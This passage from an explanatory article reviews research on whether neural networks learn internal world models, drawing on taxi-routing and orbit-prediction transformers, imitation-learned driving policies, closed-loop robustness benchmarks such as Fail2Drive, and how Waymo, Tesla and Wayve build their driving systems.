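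Vafa and colleagues also drew a map from each network's routes. They had the network produce routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and added a false street only where a route made no sense without one. The map from the random-walk network had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers across other streets. As a control, they put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, and the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

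Their tests also separated two versions of Othello-GPT that had performed similarly on legal moves and probes. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and kept at least 96 percent of its games legal at every detour rate. The other was trained on championship games, which, like efficient taxi routes, cover a narrow range of the possibilities. It scored 0.00 on compression, and only 5 percent of its games stayed legal when the researchers replaced one move in ten at random.

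### Inside the taxi network

The compression test and the map drawing both rely on a network's output. But a network's bad directions can come from a bad map or from an error in tracking its location on a good one.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network to find out which it was. At each step of a ride, this network passes a list of 1,600 numbers through 48 layers. They averaged these numbers over many visits to one intersection and subtracted the average over all intersections. They call the result, a direction in a 1,600-dimensional space, that intersection's feature. On new rides, they located the taxi by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the network's current numbers. This worked at least 90 percent of the time for 99.6 percent of intersections.

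The network also represented streets. For 99.4 percent of intersections, the feature alone was enough to recover the exact set of legal turns. To test whether the network also encoded where the streets led, the researchers trained a probe for each compass direction to predict the next intersection. The probes were right 89 percent of the time at intersections left out of their training.

To find out whether the network uses this information, the researchers edited it. In one test, the taxi was at intersection X, one move from its destination. They subtracted the feature of X from the network's activity and added the feature of another intersection, T, from which a different turn leads to the destination. If the network's output depends on these features, it should then give the turn that is correct from T. It did so in 93 percent of 200 trials, compared with none without the edit and 8 percent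 when the researchers used the features of random intersections.

The network also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a pattern of activity that encodes the bearing from the taxi to its destination. When they set the compass to a bearing they chose, the taxi headed that way. When they removed it, more than 99 percent of moves were still legal, but far fewer rides reached their destination. For destinations 18 to 32 moves away, the share of rides that arrived fell from 94 to 23 percent.

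So the map is good, and the network uses it. The illegal turns come from errors about where the taxi is:

1. After each move, the network marks its current intersection by adding that intersection's feature to its activity.
2. The features overlap. There are 4,516 of them, and 90 percent of their variation lies in just 244 dimensions, which leaves too little room to keep them all apart. A mark for one intersection therefore also raises the readings for others. The closest neighbour's reading rises by about two-thirds as much, on average.
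3. The mark is weaker when the destination is far away, and background noise grows with the number of moves the taxi has made. When a ride is at least 60 moves old and still at least 20 moves from its destination, the mark becomes much weaker than either condition alone would suggest.
4. Noise can then lift the reading for a wrong intersection above the reading for the true one. The network favours turns that are legal at the wrong intersection, and some of them don't exist where the taxi is.

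A healthy mark has a strength of about 500 in the researchers' units, which gives the true intersection a lead of about 170 over its closest neighbour. In one common type of failure, the mark drops to about 240 and the lead to about 80. Noise is typically 50 to 90, so it can erase a lead that small.

Most of these mix-ups do no harm. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar features, so the turn the network picks is often legal at both places. The network also uses its record of the last few positions, which helps it recover on later moves.

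Vafa and colleagues drew their map from rides that Beckmann and colleagues call the stress test. Origins and destinations in these rides are a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. The network made an illegal move on 8.5 percent of stress-test rides, and 57 percent of those failures happened at positions both deep into a ride and far from the destination. Such positions make up 5.4 percent of all positions in the stress test, but only 0.1 percent in rides like those in training.

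The harshest detour test leads to the same states because it forces the network to take the turn it ranks lowest, which nearly always leads away from the destination. Beckmann and colleagues ran 10,000 rides with these adversarial detours at a rate of 75 percent. The network made an illegal move on 25.6 percent of the rides and stopped in the wrong place on another 10.7 percent.

Their explanation also means that a network with the right map can get a low compression score because it loses track of its position on long routes. In all 146 pairs of routes that they examined, the network's activity identified the correct shared intersection, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures arose later, during long continuations. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept 60 other pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination. The score was 0.98 when the destination was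 one to four moves away and 0.17 when it was more than 60 moves away.

Finally, the researchers added the correct position to the network's activity after every move. The share of stress-test rides with illegal moves fell from 8.5 to 2.7 percent, so losing track of position explains most of these failures. Success on the detour test rose only from 63 to 72 percent. The correction may have been too weak to overcome the noise, or something else may also go wrong on these rides.

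Beckmann and colleagues' evidence for a coherent map applies only to networks trained on random walks. In the two networks trained on efficient routes, they could reliably identify the current intersection for only 13 and 17 percent of intersections, and their street probes were right less than a quarter of the time. The original finding of an incoherent map largely holds for these two networks.

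The two studies show that an assessor cannot tell how often a network will go wrong just from the map inside it. The shortest-path network produced valid routes on 99 percent of undisturbed rides despite having a poor map. The random-walk network had an excellent map but still drove off the street network when conditions were unusual enough. A smaller network, trained for longer on the same random walks, had about the same map but mistook its position only about a third as often.

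The comparison offers some support for the view that robustness needs a world model, since the networks with good maps handled detours far better. But training on random walks also gave those networks more practice at being off course, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of their robustness came from the map and how much from the practice.

### Predicting several turns ahead

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, tried to improve networks' internal maps while still training on the shortest-path data. They trained the networks to predict up to eight directions at once instead of one. Two routes that lead to the same future directions should then produce similar internal activity, which is what the compression test checks.

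Training a network to predict two steps ahead can also strengthen links between places that no street connects. If the data contain the routes A–C–E and B–D–E, the network learns that C and D both lead to E. Zhong and colleagues showed in a small linear model that this strengthens the link from A to D. They therefore also trained the network to bring its prediction of its later internal state closer to the state it reaches when it follows the real route. They compare this with LeCun's proposal that systems should predict abstract descriptions rather than raw data.

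The gains were small. Compression rose from 0.108 to 0.143, and the share of rides that succeeded despite detours at a rate of 1 percent rose from 69 to 73 percent, but distinction precision fell from 0.36 to 0.29. Training on random walks raises that share of rides to 99 percent, so in this task the choice of training routes matters far more than the number of steps predicted.

The random-walk network's robustness comes with longer routes. For destinations 10 to 25 moves away, its successful routes averaged 3.7 times the shortest possible length. Beckmann and colleagues found a single direction in the network's activity that controls this wandering. Adjusting it cut the average to 1.3 times the shortest length, but the share of rides that ended at the destination fell from 95 to 89 percent.

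### Orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts motion also learns the forces that cause it. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting suns and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were nearly perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

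In the simulation, the force between a sun and a planet with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at distance $r$ follows Newton's law:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The researchers looked for this law by training the network a little further on a new task, predicting forces. They gave it some of the correct forces as examples and had it predict the rest. They reasoned that a network that had already learned Newtonian mechanics should generalise from a few examples in a Newtonian way. They then described the network's predictions using symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers.

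The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none of them was Newton's. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. The same search recovered the correct law every time on a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to the experiment's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own label, so at the start of training neighbouring bins were as unrelated as distant ones. The network only partly learned which bins lie next to each other, and without good distances it could hardly work out a force that depends on distance.

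Liu and colleagues gave their own networks plain coordinates and added noise during training, which stopped small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, a probe could read the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two positions, the probe could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two recent positions are enough to calculate the next one using Newton's laws, whereas fitting an ellipse benefits from a long record.

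Liu and colleagues' task was also easier than the original one. The sun's pull had the same strength in all their simulations, so the force depended only on the planet's position, whereas the masses varied in the 2025 study.

Both of Liu and colleagues' networks contained a world model in the sense of something that predicts what happens next, but only the force-based one resembles a causal model. The force law can be used to predict what a planet will do if a passing star pulls it off course, but an ellipse fitted to past positions can't. Yet the ellipse-based network predicted undisturbed orbits better over long stretches, because a long record averages out noise. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based kind would generalise better to new conditions, but they didn't test this.

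### What each method can establish

A probe can find information in a network without showing that the network uses it. In an experiment on the shortest-path taxi network, Beckmann and colleagues trained a probe that identified the taxi's intersection 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a simpler method based on averaging. But the probe's directions had less influence on the network's output. When the researchers edited the network's representation of the taxi's position, the probe's directions produced the intended turn in 21 percent of trials, compared with 36 percent for the averages.

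Researchers also have to decide in advance what to look for. Vafa and colleagues (2025) note that probes of Othello-GPT gave different results depending on whether researchers described the discs as black and white or by whose turn it was. A probe may therefore fail only because researchers chose the wrong description.

Behavioural tests measure what a network does, which is what matters to a passenger, and they don't require access to its internals. However, different internal faults can produce the same output, which also limits any method that extracts a model from an agent's choices. A test can even give credit for consistent errors. Early in the training of one taxi network, the compression score reached 0.40 while 98 percent of its stress-test rides left the street map, because the network could accept the same wrong continuations after both routes being compared.

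Causal edits give the strongest evidence that a network uses a piece of information, but only for the situations tested. The teleportation edits in the taxi study took place after a single move, with the destination one move away. They worked very well there but did not show what would happen 60 moves into a ride. The stress test exposed the problem, and later edits explained it. An assessor would want both stress tests and edits, but can make edits only if the developer gives access to the network.

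The researchers could run these tests because they already had the true map. Without it, they couldn't have told legal turns from illegal ones or known which feature belonged to which intersection. When an accurate map exists, engineers can also build it into the system and search it for routes, as ordinary navigation software does. Such a system would pass all these taxi tests, which is an argument for using an explicit world model wherever someone can supply a correct one. No comparably complete map exists for a street full of people, so engineers can't build one into a system or check a network against it.

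The worlds in these experiments are also much simpler than a road. Manhattan has a finite number of intersections, the streets never change during a ride, every turn has exactly one result, and there is no other traffic. The taxi network receives a perfect record of its own moves and still loses track of its position, whereas a driving policy has to infer its own position and everyone else's from sensors.

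## Driving and navigation policies tested under changed conditions

The simplest way to train a driving policy is imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy recorded drivers, as the first car in the opening example did. The resulting policy can drive very well in situations like those in the recordings. Researchers explained some of its failures well before today's networks existed, and their explanations still help make sense of recent tests.

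### Why copying drivers goes wrong

In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed how small errors build up when a policy drives by itself. Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second and makes a mistake on one step in 10,000 in the situations that the human driver faced. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the policy would average 0.1 mistakes per drive of 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds.

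But a steering mistake causes policy-induced shift, because it takes the car outside the recordings. In the worst case, the policy then makes a mistake on every remaining step. If $\epsilon$ is the error rate and $T$ the number of steps, the chance that the policy has gone wrong by step $t$ is at most $\epsilon t$. The expected number of mistaken steps is therefore at most about

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon t \approx \frac{\epsilon T^2}{2}$$

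which is 50 in this example instead of 0.1. About nine drives in ten go perfectly, and in the tenth the policy is lost for half the drive on average. Doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples the damage. Ross and Bagnell's own bound is $\epsilon T^2$, or 100 steps, because it also covers policies that make most of their mistakes near the start.

A real car may do much better. If the recordings show drivers correcting a drift towards the kerb, the policy can learn to correct it too, and the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. Careful drivers seldom drift, though, so ordinary recordings contain few corrections. In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger. The policy drives, an expert marks the right action for each situation the policy encounters, and engineers add these examples to the training data and repeat. The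 random walks through Manhattan gave the taxi networks similar practice.

Copying can also teach a policy the wrong reason for an action. Pim de Haan and colleagues named this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). In their best-known example, retold in the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a camera records the road and the car's dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can predict the driver's braking well from the light, even though braking causes the light.

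Suppose the driver brakes once a minute, for three seconds, and the camera takes ten frames a second. The rule "brake if the light is on" agrees with the driver in all but two of the minute's 600 frames, or 99.7 percent of the time. It is wrong in the frame where the driver starts to brake, when the light is still off, and in the frame where the driver releases the brake, when the light is still on. When a policy that follows this rule drives the car, the light is off at the start, so the policy never brakes and the light never comes on.

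Covering the light with tape would fix this case, but other cues can mislead a policy in the same way. A car standing still in one frame is nearly always standing still in the next, so a policy that receives the car's speed as input may learn to keep a stopped car still. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calls this the inertia problem. De Haan and colleagues' remedy was to search for the true causes of the expert's actions, but they had tested it only in fairly simple artificial settings. The computation required for the search also grows exponentially with the number of features, and 20 features already give about a million possible sets of causes.

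Many later methods use reinforcement learning, in which a policy acts and learns from rewards. It practices in the situations its own mistakes lead to, and a policy that waits for a dashboard light before braking soon crashes and loses reward. *Raw2Drive*, which trains a policy this way with the help of learned world models, says that reinforcement learning can reduce both causal confusion and distribution shift, but that imitation remains the mainstream method in universities and industry. One reason is that reinforcement learning directly from camera images is unstable and needs a great deal of experience, as *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026) explains.

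*DriveZero* (2026) avoids this by training two policies. The first was trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, using compact descriptions of the traffic instead of images. The second receives only camera images and learned from the first one's drives. It still learned from another driver's behaviour, but the first policy was trained in closed loop and outperformed the humans whose recordings the simulation started from.

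### What open-loop scores miss

An open-loop test can't detect compounding errors, or a policy that copies the brake light, because the recording stays the same whatever the policy does. If a plan is half a metre off, the test counts that error once, but on the road the car would make its next decision from the wrong place.

nuScenes, a collection of real drives, is the usual source of open-loop scores. A policy plans the next three seconds, and the test measures how far the plan is from what the driver did and how often it would have hit something. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Its 220 short routes each contain one difficult situation, such as a car cutting in. Its driving score, out of 100, takes off points for collisions and broken rules. The nuScenes figures below come from Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *WorldRFT*, and the Bench2Drive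 figures from Sun, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware World Model Predictive Control for Generalizable End-to-End Autonomous Driving*.

| Policy | nuScenes: average error | nuScenes: collisions | Bench2Drive: driving score | Bench2Drive: routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 1.03 m | 0.31% | 45.8 | 16.4% |
| VAD | 0.72 m | 0.23% | 42.4 | 15.0% |
| GenAD | 0.52 m | 0.19% | 44.8 | 15.9% |

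On nuScenes, GenAD's error is half of UniAD's, and VAD's is also well below UniAD's. In closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive, UniAD does slightly better than both, and all three fail on more than four in five routes. Bench2Drive supplies its own training data, so the networks differ between columns, and the closed-loop differences are small. Even so, the nuScenes scores are almost no help in predicting which policy drives best.

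NAVSIM, another common benchmark, lies in between. A policy sees a real recorded scene and plans four seconds of driving. A simulator then works out where the car would go, but the other road users keep to their recorded paths and don't react. The score combines five measures:

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

$NC$ measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and $DAC$ measures whether it stays on drivable ground. The other metrics cover progress, time to collision and comfort. Yang and colleagues call NAVSIM closed-loop, whereas Sun and colleagues call it non-reactive. The policy never has to act on the consequences of its plan, so NAVSIM isn't closed-loop in the way needed to test whether errors compound.

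### The same road with one thing changed

A closed-loop test can mislead too, if its situations are the ones that the policy trained on. To address this, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built 100 pairs of routes in CARLA for *Fail2Drive*. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA situation. The other has the same road and traffic except for one change, such as a deer in place of a pedestrian or hay bales in place of a familiar roadblock. The changed routes cover 17 new types of situation, and the researchers ran each policy three times.

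| Policy | What it receives | Success on ordinary routes | Success on changed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% |
| Orion | Six cameras, with a language model | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | One camera, with a vision-language model | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
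| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D | True positions; hand-written rules | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The seven learned policies lost 22.8 percent of their success rate on average. SimLingo lost 31 percent, even though it builds on a model pretrained on images and text, which might have been expected to help with unfamiliar objects. The size of the drop alone is a misleading measure of robustness for the weakest policies. TCP's driving score hardly changed, from 24.7 to 24.5, because TCP was already driving badly.

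PlanT 2.0 had the largest loss, at 32 percent. This policy doesn't have to recognise anything, because the simulator gives it the true position of every object. Yet when trucks or hay bales blocked the whole road, its combined score for driving and success fell by 70 percent. In a roadworks test, it steered round the site every time when traffic cones were present, but failed every time when the researchers removed the cones and left the large warning sign. It also swerved round a mailbox on the centre line that wasn't in its way, apparently because the mailbox stood where a cone might stand. It had learned to associate cones with changing lane. Better sensors wouldn't have helped, since it already knew where everything was.

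TransFuser++ has lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, but it still drove into obstacles that were clearly visible in its lidar data. In one case it correctly detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to continue at full speed. When the researchers blocked the road with a wall, usually one printed with a life-size photograph of a road, the scores of the four strongest policies fell from nearly perfect to zero.

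People walking in the lane caused another kind of failure. SimLingo's combined score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it hit someone in 87 percent of runs. The text it generates to describe its driving often mentioned following a car or a cyclist that wasn't there.

Policies mostly ignored irrelevant objects beside the road, and when they had to slow down for something that merely looked different, the four strongest lost only 7 percent on average. The detectors in HiP-AD and TransFuser++ did better with animals built somewhat like a person. Deer and zebras often triggered braking, while pigs and crocodiles often didn't. The toy truck in the opening example posed the same problem.

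Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the policies rely on patterns peculiar to CARLA rather than reasoning about free and occupied space. The results support that conclusion and are strong evidence against trusting this sort of pattern matching, but they are weaker evidence that a car needs a world model. A car can stop in front of a wall without predicting anything if it has a rule to brake whenever lidar shows something solid in the lane. PDMLite-F2D, which did best, runs on hand-written rules, but the researchers had extended those rules to cover the new situations. Its result therefore shows that the routes can be driven, but doesn't tell us whether rules can handle situations they weren't written for.

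All of these tests took place in a simulator with imperfect graphics. The researchers claim only that a policy should pass such tests before anyone calls it robust, not that the percentages carry over to real roads.

### New cities and moved cameras

*Shift & Drift* (2026) tests planners in places absent from their training data. The planners were trained on nuPlan, a set of recorded drives from North America and Singapore, and they receive descriptions of the surrounding objects instead of images. The researchers converted aerial recordings into 1,182 simulated scenarios in San Francisco and four German cities, with many pedestrians and cyclists, and ran the planners there without further training. In a separate test, also in closed loop, they randomly disturbed the car's motion to recreate Ross and Bagnell's problem. They report that planners tend to recover less well the more closely they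 imitate recorded drivers.

A robustness score may not show which change in conditions makes a policy perform worse. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) therefore varies the scene, season, weather, time of day and surrounding traffic, both separately and in combination. The combinations matter because a policy that can handle dusk and rain separately may still fail when it rains at dusk.

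Sensors change as well, for example when a camera slips in its mounting. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested changes like this on vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements, but it used simulated robot arms, not cars. Moving the camera or the arm's starting position hurt performance the most. Rewording the instruction had much less effect, because the models relied on the instruction less than people had assumed and probably inferred the task from the picture.

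### Driving policies that use a world model

LeCun argues that predicting the results of its actions should give a policy an advantage in unfamiliar situations. Several recent driving systems include a learned world model, and their published results look impressive, but most of the comparisons change several things at once.

*WorldRFT* trains a network to predict its own internal description of the scene a moment later, which teaches it about motion without human labelling. Yang and colleagues report that it cut the collision rate on nuScenes by 83 percent, from 0.30 to 0.05 percent, compared with LAW, the system it improves on. LAW is also built around a world model, so the reduction reflects WorldRFT's other changes rather than the effect of adding a world model.

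Some of these were improvements to the network, including a pretrained component for processing three-dimensional space. Together, the network improvements brought the rate down to 0.15 percent. The rest of the reduction came from reinforcement learning with a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, which penalises almost exactly what the test measures. No published ablation (an experiment that removes one component at a time) removes the world model.

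*WorldRFT* compares less well with DiffusionDrive, which plans without a learned world model. DiffusionDrive's collision rate on nuScenes is 0.08 percent, and *WorldRFT*'s was higher until the reinforcement learning. On NAVSIM, *WorldRFT* scored 87.8 and DiffusionDrive 88.1. This comparison is also confounded, because DiffusionDrive had lidar and human-labelled training data and *WorldRFT* had only cameras. Nearly matching DiffusionDrive with less information is an achievement, but we can't tell how much the world model contributed to it.

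Both scores are now well below the best. *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026), which uses a world model to compare possible paths, reports 94.1 on the same test, where human drivers score 94.8. *DriveZero* reports a score above the human one. Its camera policy learned from another driving policy that was trained in closed-loop simulation. On this benchmark at least, such training can therefore work as well as using a world model to predict outcomes while driving.

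Sun and colleagues' system, RaWMPC, comes closer to what LeCun has in mind. It uses its world model while driving:

1. A small network proposes ten sequences of steering, accelerating and braking.
2. The world model predicts what would follow from each one over the next ten steps.
3. Other parts of the network read off how far the car would get, and the chance of a collision or a broken rule.
4. The car follows the sequence with the lowest total cost.

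The cost of a sequence is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{10} \eta_k \Big( -D_k + \sum_j \lambda_j E_{k,j} \Big)$$

where $D_k$ is progress at step $k$, $E_{k,j}$ is the predicted probability of violation $j$, and $\lambda_j$ is its weight, which is 30 for a collision. The factor $\eta_k$ gives less weight to predictions further ahead. Suppose that driving on at the next step would gain two units of distance. If we ignore later steps, the car drives on when the predicted chance of a collision is below 2/30, or about 7 percent, and stops when it's higher. Someone has to choose these weights well, and a perfect world model wouldn't choose them.

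Human drivers avoid danger, so recordings of their driving show little of what happens after a dangerous action. RaWMPC therefore trains in the simulator, where it sometimes deliberately picks actions that it predicts will end badly. When the researchers removed this deliberate risk-taking, its success rate on Bench2Drive fell from 70.5 to 61.7 percent.

RaWMPC has a success rate of 70.5 percent, slightly higher than the 69.1 percent of HiP-AD, which imitates an expert. Sun and colleagues also trained policies only in sunshine and tested them in rain. All the results in the next table are from rainy scenarios.

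| Policy | Use of a world model | Driving score: trained on sun and rain | Driving score: sun only | Success: sun and rain | Success: sun only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAW | As an aid in training | 34.5 | 23.6 | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| WoTE | To score possible paths | 36.5 | 28.7 | 7.9% | 5.2% |
| SimLingo | None as a separate part | 51.7 | 33.5 | 13.7% | 9.0% |
| RaWMPC | To score possible actions | 53.7 | 41.4 | 15.0% | 10.8% |

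RaWMPC drove best in rain, which it was not trained on. LAW and WoTE also have world models, but both did worse than SimLingo. The two policies that compare predicted futures while driving, WoTE and RaWMPC, lost 22 and 23 percent of their driving score, compared with 32 percent for LAW and 35 percent for SimLingo. However, WoTE's success rate fell by about a third, as did SimLingo's. The four policies differ in many other ways, so these results can't settle whether comparing predicted futures made the difference. A success rate of 11 percent is also too low to rely on in the rain.

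Differences in training could also explain RaWMPC's advantage. It was trained by driving in the simulator, which included crashing, whereas LAW, WoTE and SimLingo were trained by imitation. The comparison of taxi networks has the same problem.

In one ablation, RaWMPC carried out a proposed action directly instead of first comparing predicted futures, and its success rate fell from 70.5 to 31.0 percent. This shows that RaWMPC depends heavily on its predictions, but not how well a policy of the same size could perform without them, because the network that proposes actions was meant only to supply candidates for the world model to evaluate.

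Predicting further ahead helps only up to a point. RaWMPC succeeded on 28.6 percent of routes when it predicted one step ahead, 70.5 percent with ten steps and 62.4 percent with fifteen. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to errors that build up as the model predicts from its own predictions, so compounding error affects a world model as well as a policy. Even at its usual prediction range, the model recognises only 84 percent of coming collisions with vehicles. It recognises 99 percent of those with pedestrians, but about half of its pedestrian alarms are false.

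### Robots that imagine a route

*Navigation World Models* (Bar, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which LeCun also co-authored, describes a video generator with a billion parameters, trained on footage from robots' cameras and the robots' movements. Given the last few images and a movement command, it generates the image that the robot would see next. To reach a place shown in a photograph, the system simulates many sequences of movements and picks the one whose final image most resembles the photograph.

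In an open-loop test on two-second stretches of recorded robot drives, the researchers measured how far each plan departed from the robot's actual path. Planning with the world model gave an average error of 1.13, compared with 1.93 for NoMaD, a policy trained by imitation, and 1.87 for an older policy called GNM. The difference is large, but the systems differ in design and training, and planning with the world model also uses extra computation to search for each plan.

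In a more controlled comparison, NoMaD proposed the routes and the world model only chose among them, so the policy was the same in both conditions. The error fell from 1.93 to 1.83 with 16 proposals and to 1.78 with 32, which is an 8 percent improvement over 1.93. Chen et al. (2026), in *Pondering the Way*, point out that this kind of ranking can't find a good route that isn't among the candidates, and that generating more candidates takes more computation.

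These tests took place in an environment that the model knew from training. In an unfamiliar environment, Bar and colleagues tested only the model's image predictions, not its navigation. On a scale where 0 means that two images look identical, its error when predicting four seconds ahead was 0.295 in the familiar environment and 0.658 in the unfamiliar one. Some of that gap may come from differences between the two places. But the researchers also saw the predicted images drift until they resembled the training data, so a robot using them would in effect be planning a route through a different place. Adding videos from people's head-mounted cameras to the training data reduced the error in the unfamiliar environment only to 0.652 and raised it in the familiar one to 0.368.

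This supports the earlier objection to LeCun's argument, that search helps in a new place only if the model's predictions are accurate there. The clearest advantage Bar and colleagues found was that they could add a restriction after training, such as moving straight ahead before turning, and the planner would choose movements that satisfied it, usually with little loss of accuracy. A policy that maps images directly to movements would normally need retraining to do the same.

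### Comparisons that change only the world model

A few studies vary the world model and keep the rest of the system fixed. *ForeDrive* (2026) added a world model to a planner that scored 88.9 on NAVSIM without one, and the score rose by 0.7 points. The starting planner was a modified DiffusionDrive with better image features and more layers, and it already scored 0.8 points higher than the original. So ordinary improvements to the network helped about as much as the world model did.

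In *ForeDrive*, training the network to predict the future did little by itself, and most of the gain appeared only when the planner could use the predictions. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report nearly the opposite in *ReDrive*. They find that their network plans well after learning to predict the future in training, even though it makes no predictions while driving. *MV-WAM* (2026) cites a similar finding for robots from Fast-WAM. If Zhu and colleagues are right, a world model may help in training even when the finished car makes no explicit forecasts. The two driving systems differ too much to show which account holds more generally.

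What the model learns to predict also matters. In *DriveVLA-W0* (2025), a network that learned from sequences of images together with the car's actions scored 85.6 on NAVSIM, compared with 84.1 for one that learned from the images alone. This fits LeCun's view that a world model should take actions as input.

Removing a world model sometimes hurts performance more. *ProDrive* (2026) replaced its world model with a simple network that predicts a score for each path, and it became substantially worse at avoiding collisions and staying on the road. But the simple network probably also has less capacity, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prediction. In *World4Drive* (2025), the planner performed worse when it considered several possible intentions, unless it had a world model to rank them.

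In *DriveWorld-VLA* (2026), a third stage of training changed the planning error on nuScenes by only 0.01 and 0.02 at two and three seconds ahead. The paper suggests that learning to generate future scenes may not always help open-loop planning. Open-loop tests may also be too insensitive to show a benefit, because a plan's score doesn't improve when it avoids trouble that the recorded driver never got into.

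The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that a world model should be judged by whether it leads to safer choices, including in rare situations, and that realistic predictions aren't decisive evidence of its value. A direct test would run two driving policies on paired routes like Fail2Drive's. The policies would have the same size and training data, but only one would have a world model.

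*What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) ran a similar comparison with robot arms, between policies that only learn actions and policies that also learn to predict what comes next. It checked separately how much of the gain came from a larger network. Prediction helped more than the extra size did. It made the policies more robust to visual changes, and in scenes with random alterations it raised success on long tasks by 1.3 to 3.7 percent. On tasks that depend mainly on reacting to what the camera currently shows, prediction helped little and sometimes slightly hurt performance. This fits the earlier examples of the thermostat and the fielder, neither of which needs forecasts.

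## What models of the world deployed driving systems contain

Robotaxi companies describe their systems in blog posts, conference talks and letters to politicians. Outsiders can rarely check these accounts, which also go out of date quickly because Waymo and Tesla have both replaced much of their older, hand-built software with large neural networks. The companies don't publish experiments that test how their systems perform when a world model is removed.

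### One street, two designs

A car has stopped behind a delivery van that blocks its lane on a two-way street. To get past, it has to drive 30 metres in the oncoming lane, which takes about five seconds. A cyclist is coming the other way, 70 metres from the car.

A traditional modular system divides this problem into stages and has separate software for each. With some invented numbers, the stages might go like this:

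1. A map that engineers made beforehand shows where the lanes are and that cars may cross the centre line here. The car matches its sensor data to the map to work out its own position.
2. Detection software picks out a van and a cyclist in the latest sensor data.
3. Tracking software links detections over time. The cyclist was 72.5 metres away half a second ago, so she is riding at 5 metres per second.
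4. Forecasting software predicts that she will probably keep to that speed, but the street slopes down towards the car, so it allows a one-in-five chance that she speeds up to 8 metres per second.
5. The planner compares waiting with pulling out. If the cyclist keeps her speed, she and the car will be 15 metres apart when the car is back in its lane. If she speeds up, the gap will be zero.
6. A separate check requires a gap of at least ten metres in every plausible forecast. It rejects the plan to pull out, and the car waits.

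The first four stages produce an explicit world model, which an engineer can inspect afterwards to see that the car waited because the cyclist might have sped up. But the software finished its forecast before the planner chose a path, so the forecast leaves out how the cyclist would react to the car. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* presents a research method from Waymo that treats traffic as a conversation and each road user's path as a sentence made of small movements. The network can predict several paths jointly, so the cyclist's next movement can depend on the car's last one.

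Information also gets lost between stages. If the cyclist waves the car through but the tracker passes on only her position and speed, the planner gets no information about the wave. Engineers can add a field for waving, but only if they anticipate the need for it.

An end-to-end network takes in camera images and puts out steering and acceleration. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, estimates in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026) that 30 seconds of video from seven cameras comes to about two billion tokens, the units of data that a network processes. The network has to reduce these to two. The cyclist's wave is in the input, so it can affect the decision, but engineers can't look up a forecast of what the cyclist will do. If the car waits, the network may have predicted where the cyclist would be, or it may have learned that human drivers wait when a cyclist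 appears about that large in the image.

### What three companies put in the car

The table sets out the companies' own accounts of their current systems.

| | Waymo | Tesla | Wayve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Driverless in several US cities | Driverless in Austin, Houston and Dallas; driver assistance elsewhere | London, with a safety driver |
| Explicit parts | Objects, road layout, forecasts, proposed paths | Optional outputs, such as objects and 3D scenes | One end-to-end network without hand-coded rules |
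| Map | Detailed map, as one input among several | Maps and navigation data, as inputs | No dependence on detailed maps |
| Human help | Remote staff advise the car | Remote staff advise the car and can drive it very slowly | The safety driver can take over |

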